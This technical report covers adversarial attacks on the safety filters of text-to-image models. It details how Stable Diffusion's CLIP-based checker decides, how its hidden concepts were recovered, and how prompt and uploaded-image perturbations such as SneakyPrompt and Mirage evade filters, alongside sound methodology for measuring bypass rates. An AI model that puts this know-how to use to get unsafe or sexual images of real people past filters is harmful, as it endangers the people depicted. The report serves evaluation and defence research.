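# Adversarial Perturbations Against the Safety Filters of Text-to-Image Models: Pixel, Embedding and Latent Space

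## How text-to-image systems filter images, and where they can be attacked

Text-to-image models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, the prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen made the technique widely known in 2022. That August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves) anyone can download. Current open models include Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage, FLUX and Z-Image. All of these models can produce sexual, violent or disturbing images, known in the field as NSFW ("not safe for work"), so companies that offer such models to the public commonly add filters. A *prompt filter* is a classifier or word list that checks the user's text before generation. A *safety checker* is a classifier that checks the generated image and blocks it if it scores as unsafe.

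The filters matter because text-to-image models can produce sexual images of real people and of children, and the European Union has banned AI systems that generate such material since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This test includes foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification".

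Most of these filters are neural networks. An attacker who can work out how a neural classifier responds to small changes in its input can often find a change that flips the classifier's output while the picture looks the same to a person. Such a change is called an *adversarial perturbation*. How much it threatens a text-to-image service depends on where in the system the attacker can insert it and what happens to it before it reaches the filter.

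### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a red bicycle against a brick wall". The generator's text encoder processes this prompt first. An encoder is a network that turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers), so that similar inputs get similar vectors. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector for each. The rest of the generator receives the prompt only through these vectors, called *conditioning vectors*.

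To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to a picture step by step until only noise remains, and the network learns to predict the noise in each version. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of these models, describes a single noising step as a draw of x_t from a normal distribution with mean √(1−β_t)·x_(t−1) and variance β_t. Each step fades the old picture slightly and adds a little fresh noise, with β_t setting the proportion. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise, and at each step the network predicts the noise and the software removes some of it. Many recent models use flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns a continuous path from noise to image, but the order of events is the same.

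Working directly on colour values would be slow, because an image 512 pixels square has 786,432 of them, three for each pixel. Practical systems therefore work in a compressed *latent space* (Han and Lee, 2026, *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*). They use a separate network, a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a latent and whose decoder expands a latent into an image. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512-pixel image holds 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as the image. A text-only request needs just the decoder, because the starting latent is random.

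The prompt enters at every denoising step through cross-attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q comes from the half-finished latent, K and V come from the conditioning vectors, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Cross-attention gives each region of the latent a weight for each token, and the region takes in information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. They predict the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once with an empty one (ε_∅), and use ε_∅ + ω(ε_c − ε_∅), where a larger ω makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Several safety methods alter this formula.

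After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into colour values, a point in *pixel space*. The safety checker runs on that image, and the user receives it if it passes. Stable Diffusion's checker replaces any image that fails with a black rectangle.

### Gradients and CLIP

Two ideas recur in the literature on attacking such systems. The first is the gradient. For a function that takes in numbers and outputs a single number, the gradient lists how fast the output rises or falls as each input changes. Developers train a network by computing the gradient of its error with respect to the weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and adjust the input to increase the error. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, gives the general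 form of the attack as finding the change Δx that maximises L(θ, x + Δx, y) while ‖Δx‖_p stays below ε. Here x is the image, θ the classifier's weights, y the correct label and L the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. Because the attacker can alter hundreds of thousands of colour values, changes that are individually too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

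Computing a gradient requires a chain of differentiable operations from the variable being changed to the target score, and the weights of every network in that chain. An attacker therefore can't compute a gradient through a list of banned words, or through a hosted service that returns only an image or a refusal. Longer chains take more memory and time, and the chain from the starting noise includes every denoising step.

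The second idea is CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on captioned images so that an image's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Closeness here means cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can therefore serve as a general-purpose classifier without further training. To test whether a photograph shows a bicycle, one compares its vector with the vector for the word "bicycle".

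In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the generator uses a CLIP text encoder for the prompt, and the safety checker uses a CLIP image encoder for the finished picture. "An attack in CLIP's embedding space" could therefore mean an attack on the text embeddings that guide generation or on the image embeddings that the checker uses to flag unsafe images. An attacker may be able to manipulate only one of the two.

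### Safeguards by position

Prompt filters act first. The simplest match the text against a list of words, while others compare its embedding with those of known NSFW terms or run a trained text classifier. Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026), a proposal for moving safeguards inside the generator, notes that services tend to choose compact encoders such as BERT because they need answers in real time, but the encoders' small capacity limits accuracy. These encoders are separate from the generator's own, so the filter and the generator can represent the same sentence differently, and a prompt that the filter scores as harmless may still lead the generator to produce an unsafe image. *InGuard* removes this mismatch by running its risk classifier on the generator's text embeddings, though the classifier can still misjudge them.

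Developers can also change the generator itself, starting with its training data. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, argue that removing sensitive images before training is probably much more effective than any output filter, though they did not test this. Methods such as Concept Ablation and Erased Stable Diffusion retrain an existing model so that a chosen concept no longer produces the matching picture. They require extra training and can damage harmless concepts close to the erased one. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. SAFREE shifts the vectors of suspicious tokens away from a region associated with unsafe concepts, and Safe Latent Diffusion adds a guidance term that pushes each step away from unsafe content. None of these changes to the generator outputs a safe-or-unsafe decision for an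 attacker to evade, so an attack on them succeeds only if the suppressed content comes back.

Detection during generation is newer and works because a half-finished latent already determines much of the final picture. From the noisy latent z_t and the predicted noise ε_θ, a system can estimate the finished latent in one step as ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t, where ᾱ_t measures how much of the original signal remains at step t. The formula subtracts the predicted noise and rescales what is left. Han and Lee decode this estimate into a rough image and score it with two ordinary image checkers. Repeating this is slow, so they train a small network to reproduce the combined score directly from the latent, and they use its score to steer the remaining steps away from unsafe content. The detector in *InGuard* also works on the estimated latent, but it stops generation when the score is high.

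The safety checker runs last, on the finished image. Blocking an image at this point wastes the computation used to generate it, and a user whose image is wrongly blocked gets nothing. But unlike filters at earlier stages, the checker examines the picture the user would receive, so it can catch unsafe content whichever earlier stage let it through.

### How a safety checker decides

Researchers have reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's checker more thoroughly than any other. Its developers published the code without an explanation, and Rando and colleagues worked out the procedure for version 1.4. The checker rescales the image's colour values to match CLIP's training data, then uses CLIP's image encoder to convert the image into a vector v of 768 numbers. It compares v with 17 stored vectors, c_1 to c_17, each of which is the CLIP text embedding of a short word or phrase such as "nude".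 Each concept has its own similarity threshold τ_i, between 0.18 and 0.22. The thresholds are well below the maximum of 1 because CLIP's image and text vectors rarely align closely, even when picture and caption match.

Before the main comparison, the checker compares v with three further vectors, the "special care" concepts, all of which describe young children. A match with any of them lowers all 17 thresholds. The whole rule is then:

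> The filter blocks the image if cos(v, c_i) > τ_i − δ for at least one i, where δ = 0.01 if the image matches a special-care concept and δ = 0 otherwise.

Take an image whose similarity to one concept is 0.195 where the threshold is 0.20, and which stays below every other threshold. The checker lets it through. If the same image also matches a special-care concept, the effective threshold falls to 0.19 and the checker blocks it. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two values of δ the wrong way round; the description in its main text gives the version above.)

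The developers released only the 17 vectors and withheld the words behind them, saying this would spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through the same text encoder and looking for exact matches, much as an attacker recovers a weak password from its stored hash. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. A little-known public list from LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, later confirmed the result. All 17 concern nudity or sex. The checker has no rule for violence or gore, so a violent image that passes it in later experiments is not evidence of a successful attack.

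Because the rule reduces the whole picture to a single vector, everything in the scene affects the score. Rando and colleagues found that explicit content was more likely to pass in a crowded scene because the harmless details move the vector away from the stored concept, an effect they call dilution. One such scene passed about half the time without any optimised perturbation. The checker also blocks harmless images. When they requested pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15, though none were explicit. The same request with Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman triggered no blocks. CLIP places pictures of Trump near the vector for "nsfw". Rando and colleagues did not systematically count either kind of error, so these examples do not show how often the rule fails.

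Many researchers use NudeNet to judge whether a generated image contains nudity. Its detector locates exposed body parts and scores each one separately, which in principle makes it less prone to dilution when a small explicit region appears in a busy scene. Rando and colleagues suggest a possible remedy for dilution along these lines, splitting an image into components and checking each one. The NudeNet package also contains a classifier, trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures, that labels the whole image as explicit or not. Qu and colleagues test this classifier. Readers need to know which of the two models an experiment used to interpret a result reported for "NudeNet".

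Trained image classifiers learn the boundary between safe and unsafe images from labelled examples rather than relying on a few chosen words. The LAION NSFW detector feeds CLIP's image vector to a small additional network that outputs a score. LAION built it to screen web-scale collections of photographs, and it covers mainly nudity and sexual content. Q16, another common choice, compares CLIP's image vector with two learned vectors, one for "morally positive" images and one for "morally negative" ones. Its developers fitted these vectors to 2,941 photographs with moral ratings. Q16 covers harm and degradation but, according to Qu and colleagues, not sexual content, so researchers often run it alongside NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. MultiHeaded attaches five separate classifiers to CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Unusually, it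 was trained on AI-generated images, 800 in total.

Four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP as their first stage; the exception is NudeNet. The four classifiers have different decision rules, but a perturbation that moves an image's CLIP vector changes the input to all of them. Only experiments can show whether a perturbation computed against one of these classifiers works on another, since the rules may respond to different directions of movement and the classifiers may use different versions of CLIP.

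The newest moderators are vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take an image and a written instruction and reply in text. An operator can spell out a policy in the instruction, and so cover categories such as hate symbols or deception, for which older checkers have patchy rules or none. However, the decisions are less predictable. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, then a current OpenAI model, three differently worded instructions, trained a second language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe or uncertain, and took the majority of the three. The results varied with the wording. On the F1 score, which combines missed unsafe images and false alarms into a single figure between 0 and 1, GPT-4V reached 0.61 with a bare request to classify the image and 0.68 and 0.71 with the two instructions that set out the policy. Classifying a thousand images took about 50 minutes and cost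 about $20, which was then too slow and expensive for screening large collections. Researchers now also use such models as judges. *InGuard*, for example, uses Qwen3.7-Plus to decide which of its generated images count as risky.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Han and Lee describe attacks at three stages (the prompt, the denoising process and the finished image) and argue that if only one stage is protected, an attacker can move to another. This is true of the research literature as a whole, but it overstates the options of any particular attacker, because most of the stages run on the provider's computers. The table below divides the system into more stages. Its last column concerns an ordinary user of a hosted service, who works through a website, app or public API and has no access to the machines behind it.

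| Surface | What the attacker changes | What lies between the change and the safety checker | Within reach of a hosted user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Words or characters | Prompt filter, text encoder, denoising, decoder | Yes |
| Uploaded image, for editing | Colour values | Any filter on uploads, compression into a latent, denoising, decoder | Yes, if the service accepts uploads |
| Image used as a prompt | Colour values | Any filter on uploads, the generator's image encoder, denoising, decoder | Yes, if the service offers it |
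| Conditioning vectors | The output of the generator's encoders | Denoising, decoder | No |
| Starting noise | The random latent | Denoising, decoder | At most by choosing a seed number |
| Latents during denoising | The half-finished latent | Remaining steps, decoder | No |
| Final image | Colour values | Nothing | Not before the check |

A user can supply a picture either to be edited or to serve as a prompt. In editing, the system compresses the picture into a latent, adds some noise and denoises it guided by the text, so the output keeps much of the original layout. When the picture is a prompt, an encoder turns it into conditioning vectors, which influence content or style as words do. Wei and colleagues describe Uni-ControlNet, an add-on for existing generators that accepts CLIP image embeddings of this kind, as well as edge maps and depth maps, which fix the outlines and spatial arrangement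 of a scene. Image input gives an attacker finer control than text. Colour values can change by tiny amounts in any direction, which suits gradient methods, whereas text changes only in whole characters or tokens. A gradient may therefore point to an ideal conditioning vector that no sequence of words produces.

Users can perturb an image they upload, but the autoencoder's compression, fresh noise or the many denoising steps may erase the perturbation before the checker runs. Attacks are easiest to compute on the final image, which goes straight to the checker, but users of a hosted service cannot alter it in time because the provider runs the checker before the image leaves its servers. Some services give users limited control over the starting noise by letting them enter a seed, a whole number from which the software derives the noise. Users can try one random start after another this way,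 but they cannot shape the noise towards a goal.

Wei and colleagues call the black-box setting, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, the most difficult and the most realistic, and contrast it with the full access common for open-source models. The two can overlap when an attacker knows a system's internals but controls only its inputs. For example, if a company builds a service on an open model with a published safety checker, an attacker can download both, compute gradients locally, and then submit the resulting prompt or image to the service as an ordinary user.

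Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware controls every row of the table, but they rarely need a perturbation because the checker is separate software that they can leave out. Attacks on latents or on the final image are mainly useful when someone else applies the filter afterwards, e.g. when a person generates a picture privately and then posts it to a platform that screens uploads with its own classifier. The attacker can then alter the final image and only has to deceive the platform's classifier.

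## What the attacker is assumed to know and control, and how success is counted

Attackers with very different powers may face the same classifier. One might upload a finished picture to a platform, while another types a prompt into a hosted generator. Security researchers describe these differences with a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it, and how much they may change an input.

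### Goal

A filter can make two kinds of error, and an attacker usually wants only one of them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, illustrates this with face recognition. An intruder trying to enter a secure building needs the system to mistake them for someone with access, not just for anyone else. For a safety checker, the useful error is scoring an unsafe image as safe. Qu and colleagues tested robustness on images that each classifier had labelled correctly, and their method covers flips in both directions. Their figures therefore describe a classifier's general stability, which is related to its resistance to evasion but not the same.

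For an attack to succeed, the image must also stay unsafe. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), an early automated attack on prompts, starts from a prompt that the filter blocks and counts a new prompt as adversarial only if it passes the filter and produces an image with a similar visual meaning. Older attacks on text classifiers don't have this second condition, and Yang and colleagues note that the prompts they find may pass the filter but lose the unsafe content.

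"Targeted" has at least three meanings in this literature. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it for an attack that forces one particular wrong label, as opposed to any wrong label. This distinction disappears when the only labels are safe and unsafe. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack untargeted if it makes the generator draw something other than what the prompt describes, and targeted if it gets prohibited content past the safeguards. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter goal, in which the output must also match a reference picture or description that the attacker supplies. This goal conflicts with evasion, because the closer the output comes to an explicit target, the easier it is for the checker to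 recognise.

### Knowledge and access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, a white-box attacker needs to know only the architecture and parameters. This is closer to what most studies mean, since an attacker can compute gradients without the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the normal interface returns, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Of the capabilities NIST lists, the two that matter most here are control over the inputs the deployed model receives and the ability to query it.

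Published studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker can learn from the filter. Qu and colleagues give the attacker the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. A weaker assumption is that the attacker can see the checker's numerical scores and thresholds. According to Shi and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion, an earlier attack that alters both text and images, needs this information to get past the checker. Their comparison table contradicts this, because it lists the image version of the attack as not bypassing the checker at all. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees whether each filter passed or blocked the request. Some prompt filters built on language models also return a written reason for a refusal, which helps the attacker decide what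 to rewrite. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker sees only an accept or reject decision.

Even a single allow-or-block answer is useful to an attacker who can query the filter many times. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that such explicit answers let attackers probe for the filter's boundary. Their proposed defence instead returns a picture with the offending region edited. This removes the clearest signal, although an attacker can still inspect the picture to see what survived.

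The number of queries belongs in the threat model. Yang and colleagues assume that each query costs money and try to use as few as possible. They also distinguish between an attacker who searches for a new prompt each time and one who reuses an earlier prompt, which saves queries and lowers the risk of detection. Chen and colleagues leave the abuse of rate limits and accounts out of scope. A method can score well under such rules even if it first triggers a run of refusals that might get a real account suspended.

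In attacks labelled "black-box", often only part of the pipeline is hidden from the attacker. The attacker in *SneakyPrompt* cannot see inside the online service but runs a text encoder locally. This can be the same encoder that Stable Diffusion uses, in which case the attacker knows that component completely, but for DALL·E 2 it has to be a similar public model because OpenAI kept the encoder private. Shi and colleagues also assume that the attacker has an encoder similar to the generator's, and they take theirs from public CLIP models. Many generators that accept image prompts also use CLIP, so the two encoders may be closely matched. Under the definitions used here, both attacks are grey-box whenever the local encoder matches the real one, even though the checker stays hidden.

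Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, since the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Whoever publishes a checker gives up this advantage, because attackers can study it for as long as they like and the published copies can't be recalled. A hosted provider can still update its filter after each wave of attacks. Most experiments keep the filter fixed, so they measure only one round, whereas in practice the attacker and defender would keep responding to each other.

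### The perturbation budget

For images, researchers usually state the budget as a limit, ε, on a norm, which measures the overall size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 lets each one move by about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every value in a 512-pixel-square image by 0.01, which is too faint to see, gives an L2 norm of about 8.9. Turning 26 black pixels white gives nearly the same L2 norm but can leave a visible speck. Studies that use different norms therefore can't be compared by ε alone, and comparison is harder still if one budget limits changes to colour values and another limits changes to the numbers in a latent.

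Many papers give the attacker a budget because they assume that the change must be invisible, and Gilmer and colleagues complain that few say why. They describe five levels of freedom an attacker might have. In the first and strictest, the attacker is given an image and may only change it in ways that people can't notice. In the second, the attacker may change that image visibly but must preserve its content. In the third, the attacker chooses the starting image, and the result must look natural. In the fourth, the attacker again chooses the starting image, but the result only has to contain a certain kind of content. In the fifth, the attacker may use any input.

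In one of their scenarios, which is close to the subject of this report, a person wants to post compromising images of someone on social media and has to get them past an automated filter. The victim must remain recognisable, but the attacker can accept visible cropping, borders or blotches. A checker that withstands every invisible change may therefore still fail against this person. If a checker fails under a tiny perturbation budget, it also fails against an attacker with a larger one, because the larger budget allows all the same changes.

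Shi and colleagues limit the change to an uploaded image so that it looks the same as the original, for stealth. Stealth is useful if a moderator or an upload filter examines the uploaded image. Otherwise, the user of a hosted service has nobody to hide the change from, and the limit serves mainly to make experiments comparable. Prompts have no natural norm for measuring the size of a change. Chen and colleagues set no limit on how much the wording may change and instead have the attacker maximise the CLIP similarity between the blocked request and the generated picture.

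### Who runs the filter

All of this assumes that someone other than the attacker operates the filter, which is often untrue for open-weight models. A user who runs the model locally can remove the filter instead of deceiving it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), the source of one of the retraining methods described earlier, cites a public tutorial on doing this from August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released. Gilmer and colleagues make the general point that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal than causing a classification error, research on such errors may miss what matters for that system's security.

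The objection is sound for private use, and it rules out many loose claims about "breaking" Stable Diffusion's filter. It doesn't apply where the attacker does not control the filter, as at a hosted service or a platform that screens uploads. It makes no difference to a platform screening uploads whether a picture came from a generator with a checker, a generator without one, or a camera.

Many researchers attack this checker even though its users can delete it, partly because it is convenient. *DiffGuard* (2024), a proposal for a text-based filter, describes the checker in Hugging Face's diffusers library as the only open one made for diffusion models and a focal point of research. There is also a good scientific reason to use an open checker as a stand-in for closed ones. Researchers can compute its gradients, measure its worst case and repeat each other's work. Hosted services permit none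 of this. NIST gives the same reason for white-box testing in general: it shows how a system holds up against the strongest adversary, and whether a proposed mitigation helps. Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of their gradient tests because OpenAI does not release its gradients, so its absence from the results is no evidence that it would have resisted.

How far the findings carry over depends on how closely the provider's filter resembles the open checker. They carry over directly if the provider uses the open checker itself, and they may carry over if it uses a different classifier built on CLIP. If nobody outside the company knows what it uses, a result on the open checker is a reason to test the company's filter but can't replace that test. Yang and colleagues report that none of the prompts from Rando and colleagues' earlier manual attack on Stable Diffusion got past the filter of DALL·E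 2. Those prompts relied on dilution, and there was no particular reason to expect another company's filter to have the same weakness.

Rando and colleagues want safety measures to be fully open and documented. Stable Diffusion's developers obscured theirs, which made it hard for application developers to learn what the filter missed or to improve it. Openness also helps attackers by giving them gradients. This adds little risk for a model that anyone can download, because a local user can already remove the checker. The risk is greater for a hosted service or an upload filter that relies on the same code.

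### What changes, and where the objective is measured

Researchers sort attacks into pixel, embedding and latent attacks, but the label can refer either to the *optimised variable*, which is the quantity the attacker changes, or to the space in which the attacker measures progress. The two differ in *Mirage*, where the attacker changes the colour values of an uploaded picture but measures progress using the picture's vector in a CLIP-like encoder. The attacker tries to move that vector closer to the prohibited target and away from concepts that filters commonly block. The attack could be mistaken for an embedding attack because progress is measured in embedding space, although the attacker never edits an embedding.

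The same can happen with latents. A user might change the pixels of a photograph so that the generator's autoencoder compresses it to nearly the same latent as a different picture. The user is then perturbing pixels to meet an objective defined in latent space.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes two attacks that both change the prompt but optimize different objectives. Both add or replace words in a Stable Diffusion prompt to make the generator draw the wrong thing, with no filter involved. ATM generates the image, runs an image classifier on it and tries to raise the classifier's loss. This takes a lot of compute because it requires a gradient through the whole generator. Zhuang and colleagues avoid that computation by never generating an image. They look for the added characters that most reduce the cosine similarity between the new and original prompts in the space of the generator's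 text encoder.

| Attack or test | Optimised variable | Where the objective is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Pixels of the image under test | The classifier's loss |
| Mirage (Shi and colleagues) | Pixels of an uploaded image | Embedding space of a stand-in for the generator's encoder; then the checker's accept or reject |
| SneakyPrompt (Yang and colleagues) | Words in the prompt | CLIP similarity between the output image and the original request; the filter's decision |
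| Chen and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | CLIP similarity, as above; the decisions of both filters |
| ATM | Words in the prompt | An image classifier's loss on the output image |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Characters added to the prompt | Embedding space of the generator's text encoder |

None of the six changes an embedding or a latent directly. Doing so requires access to the pipeline's internals, which a hosted user doesn't have. The optimised variable therefore determines who could carry out the attack, and the budget should limit that variable. If a direct attack on an embedding finds a vector that no prompt or upload could produce, it shows that the later stages are sensitive to that vector, but not that any user could exploit the sensitivity.

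The space in which the objective is measured determines how much computation an attack needs and how much the attacker has to guess. An objective measured at the encoder's output, for example, takes little computation but is only a proxy for the real goal. Zhuang and colleagues' method assumes that a prompt with a very different vector will produce a very different picture. Mirage assumes that an image far from blocked concepts in one encoder will also be far from them in the checker's encoder. Shi and colleagues recognise that this may fail near the checker's threshold, so they follow the optimisation with a few queries to the real system.

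### Three rates

The *bypass rate* is the share of attempts that the filter lets through. The *end-to-end success rate* is the share that pass every filter and still yield unsafe content. If 80 of 100 attempts pass and 30 of those yield unsafe images, the bypass rate is 80% and the end-to-end success rate is 30%. The other 50 images that passed no longer contained unsafe content, so passing them was not a filter error.

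Someone evaluating the checker by itself also needs its miss rate, the share of unsafe images it fails to block. The bypass rate is 80% whether or not the 20 blocked images were unsafe, but the miss rate changes. If all 20 were unsafe, the checker received 50 unsafe images and missed 30, a miss rate of 60%. If all 20 were harmless, it received 30 unsafe images and missed every one, a miss rate of 100%.

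Authors use these terms inconsistently. Yang and colleagues call their measure a bypass rate, but they count only prompts that pass the filter and keep the unsafe content. In the example, they would report 30% if each attempt took one query. Chen and colleagues report both a bypass rate and an average CLIP similarity. These can't be combined into an end-to-end rate, because the average can be high even when many images have lost the content.

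*Robust accuracy* is measured by testing a classifier alone, and is the share of perturbed images that it still labels correctly. Qu and colleagues perturb only images that the classifier labeled correctly beforehand, so robust accuracy equals one minus the attack's success rate. If a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 63 of those, its robust accuracy is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Measured over all 100 images, it would be 7%, which is closer to what an operator would experience but includes the classifier's original errors as well as the effect of the attack.

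Averaging robust accuracy over several kinds of perturbation can badly overstate a classifier's robustness. Qu and colleagues average over four kinds, one of which is random noise that hardly affects any of the classifiers. For the five conventional classifiers, the averages lie between 0.290 and 0.507. Robust accuracy is only between 0.000 and 0.003 under projected gradient descent, a method that takes repeated small steps along the gradient and stays within the budget. The second range is the relevant one because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

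### What can distort a reported rate

Most of the systematic work on these problems concerns language models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and ask when two such estimates can be compared. They accept that a single success can prove a vulnerability exists, which is often all a tester wants to know. The difficulty arises when people compare rates to claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another.

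The success count depends first on the starting prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of attacks and found that they included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering such questions violates no reasonable policy, yet the comparison counted the answers as successes. An image study makes the same mistake if it starts with prompts whose pictures were never unsafe, or that the filter would have passed anyway, such as violent prompts in a test of Stable Diffusion's checker. Yang and colleagues avoid this by starting with prompts that the filter blocks. A study that does not do so needs a control with no perturbation. In the example above, if 25 unsafe images would have passed without the attack, the attack raised the total only from 25 to 30.

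Repeated attempts can greatly raise a success rate. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on a language model. One attack had 392 tries per request and scored 0.89, the other had a single try and scored 0.31, and the published conclusion was that the first was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent a different model a set of unaltered requests, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as a success. The best specialised attack in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, under a similar but not identical judge.

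The same error can occur with image generators, because each new seed gives a new picture and another chance of success. A fair test of a perturbation allows the plain prompt as many seeds as the perturbed one. The average success rate per try is also not enough to predict how many prompts will succeed at least once over several tries. If every prompt succeeds 10% of the time, ten tries will produce a success for about 65% of prompts. If one prompt in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is the same, but ten tries will produce a success for only 10% of prompts.

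The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per request or per query. An attacker who needs five queries for each of ten requests succeeds on 100% of the requests but 20% of the queries. A prompt that worked once during a search may also fail with another seed, so Yang and colleagues treat re-use as a separate scenario.

The last source of distortion is the judge that decides whether an image is unsafe. People can do this, but large studies generally use a classifier. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

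> TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, both with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, and an overall accuracy figure hides this. In the running example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 would find 27 of the 30 unsafe images among the 80 that passed, add 10 of the 50 harmless ones, and report an end-to-end success rate of 37%.

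The classifiers that studies usually use to judge images are not especially accurate. Qu and colleagues tested the common pairing of Q16 and NudeNet on ordinary images and obtained an F1 of 0.665 on the categories that the two cover. A perturbation computed to move an image's CLIP vector away from unsafe concepts may fool Q16 as well as the safety checker, because Q16 is built on CLIP. A study that relies on Q16 would then count the image as harmless and understate the attack's success.

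An evaluation can also count too many successes. Yang et al. and Chen et al. use CLIP similarity to steer the search, and Chen et al. also use it to measure how well the result kept its meaning. A search that selects for a high score will find some images that score well for the wrong reasons. Using the safety checker as the judge doesn't solve this, because every image that passes would count as safe and the end-to-end success rate would always be zero. If a different classifier is the judge, a "success" is a disagreement between two fallible models, and some of those disagreements are the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova et al. recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. In practice, someone has to label a sample of the perturbed images by hand.

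## What theory predicts for each space

An attacker tries to solve a constrained optimisation problem by finding a perturbation δ to the image x that raises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as much as possible within a given limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state this limit more generally as a set S of allowed changes, e.g. every δ whose L∞ norm is at most ε. If the classifier gets x + δ wrong, x + δ is an adversarial example.

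*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of a wrong classification. Here f is the classifier's label, c is the true label, x is the original image and x′ is the perturbed image. The first definition requires that the decision has changed, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The second requires that the new decision differs from the original image's true label, f(x′) ≠ c(x). The third, which is the strictest for present purposes, requires that it differs from the perturbed image's true label, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). All three nearly coincide if the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the image shows. They differ for larger changes. For example, an image that passes the filter because it has lost its unsafe content meets the first two definitions but not the third.

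*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) derives how large a perturbation must be to fool a classifier while preserving the content. In its simplest model, the classifier and the true labelling rule are both linear, so each scores an input x by a weighted sum of its entries. An attack that leaves the true score unchanged can use only ŵ⊥, the part of the classifier's weight vector ŵ that is perpendicular to the true weight vector. If the perturbation's L2 norm can be at most ε, such an attack exists exactly when ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|. If the two weight vectors point in the same direction, ŵ⊥ is zero and the attacker cannot change the classification without changing the true score. If their cosine is 0.9, ŵ⊥ is 0.44 times as long as ŵ, and the attacker needs a perturbation 2.3 times as large as one that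 is free to change the content.

### Following the gradient

The cheapest way to search for a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker computes the gradient once and uses its sign to find which direction of change in each colour value raises the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. If the score is linear, no other change within the same L∞ limit raises the loss more. If the loss is curved, the gradient at the starting image may not accurately predict how the loss changes further away.

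Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps:

> x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL at x_t) )

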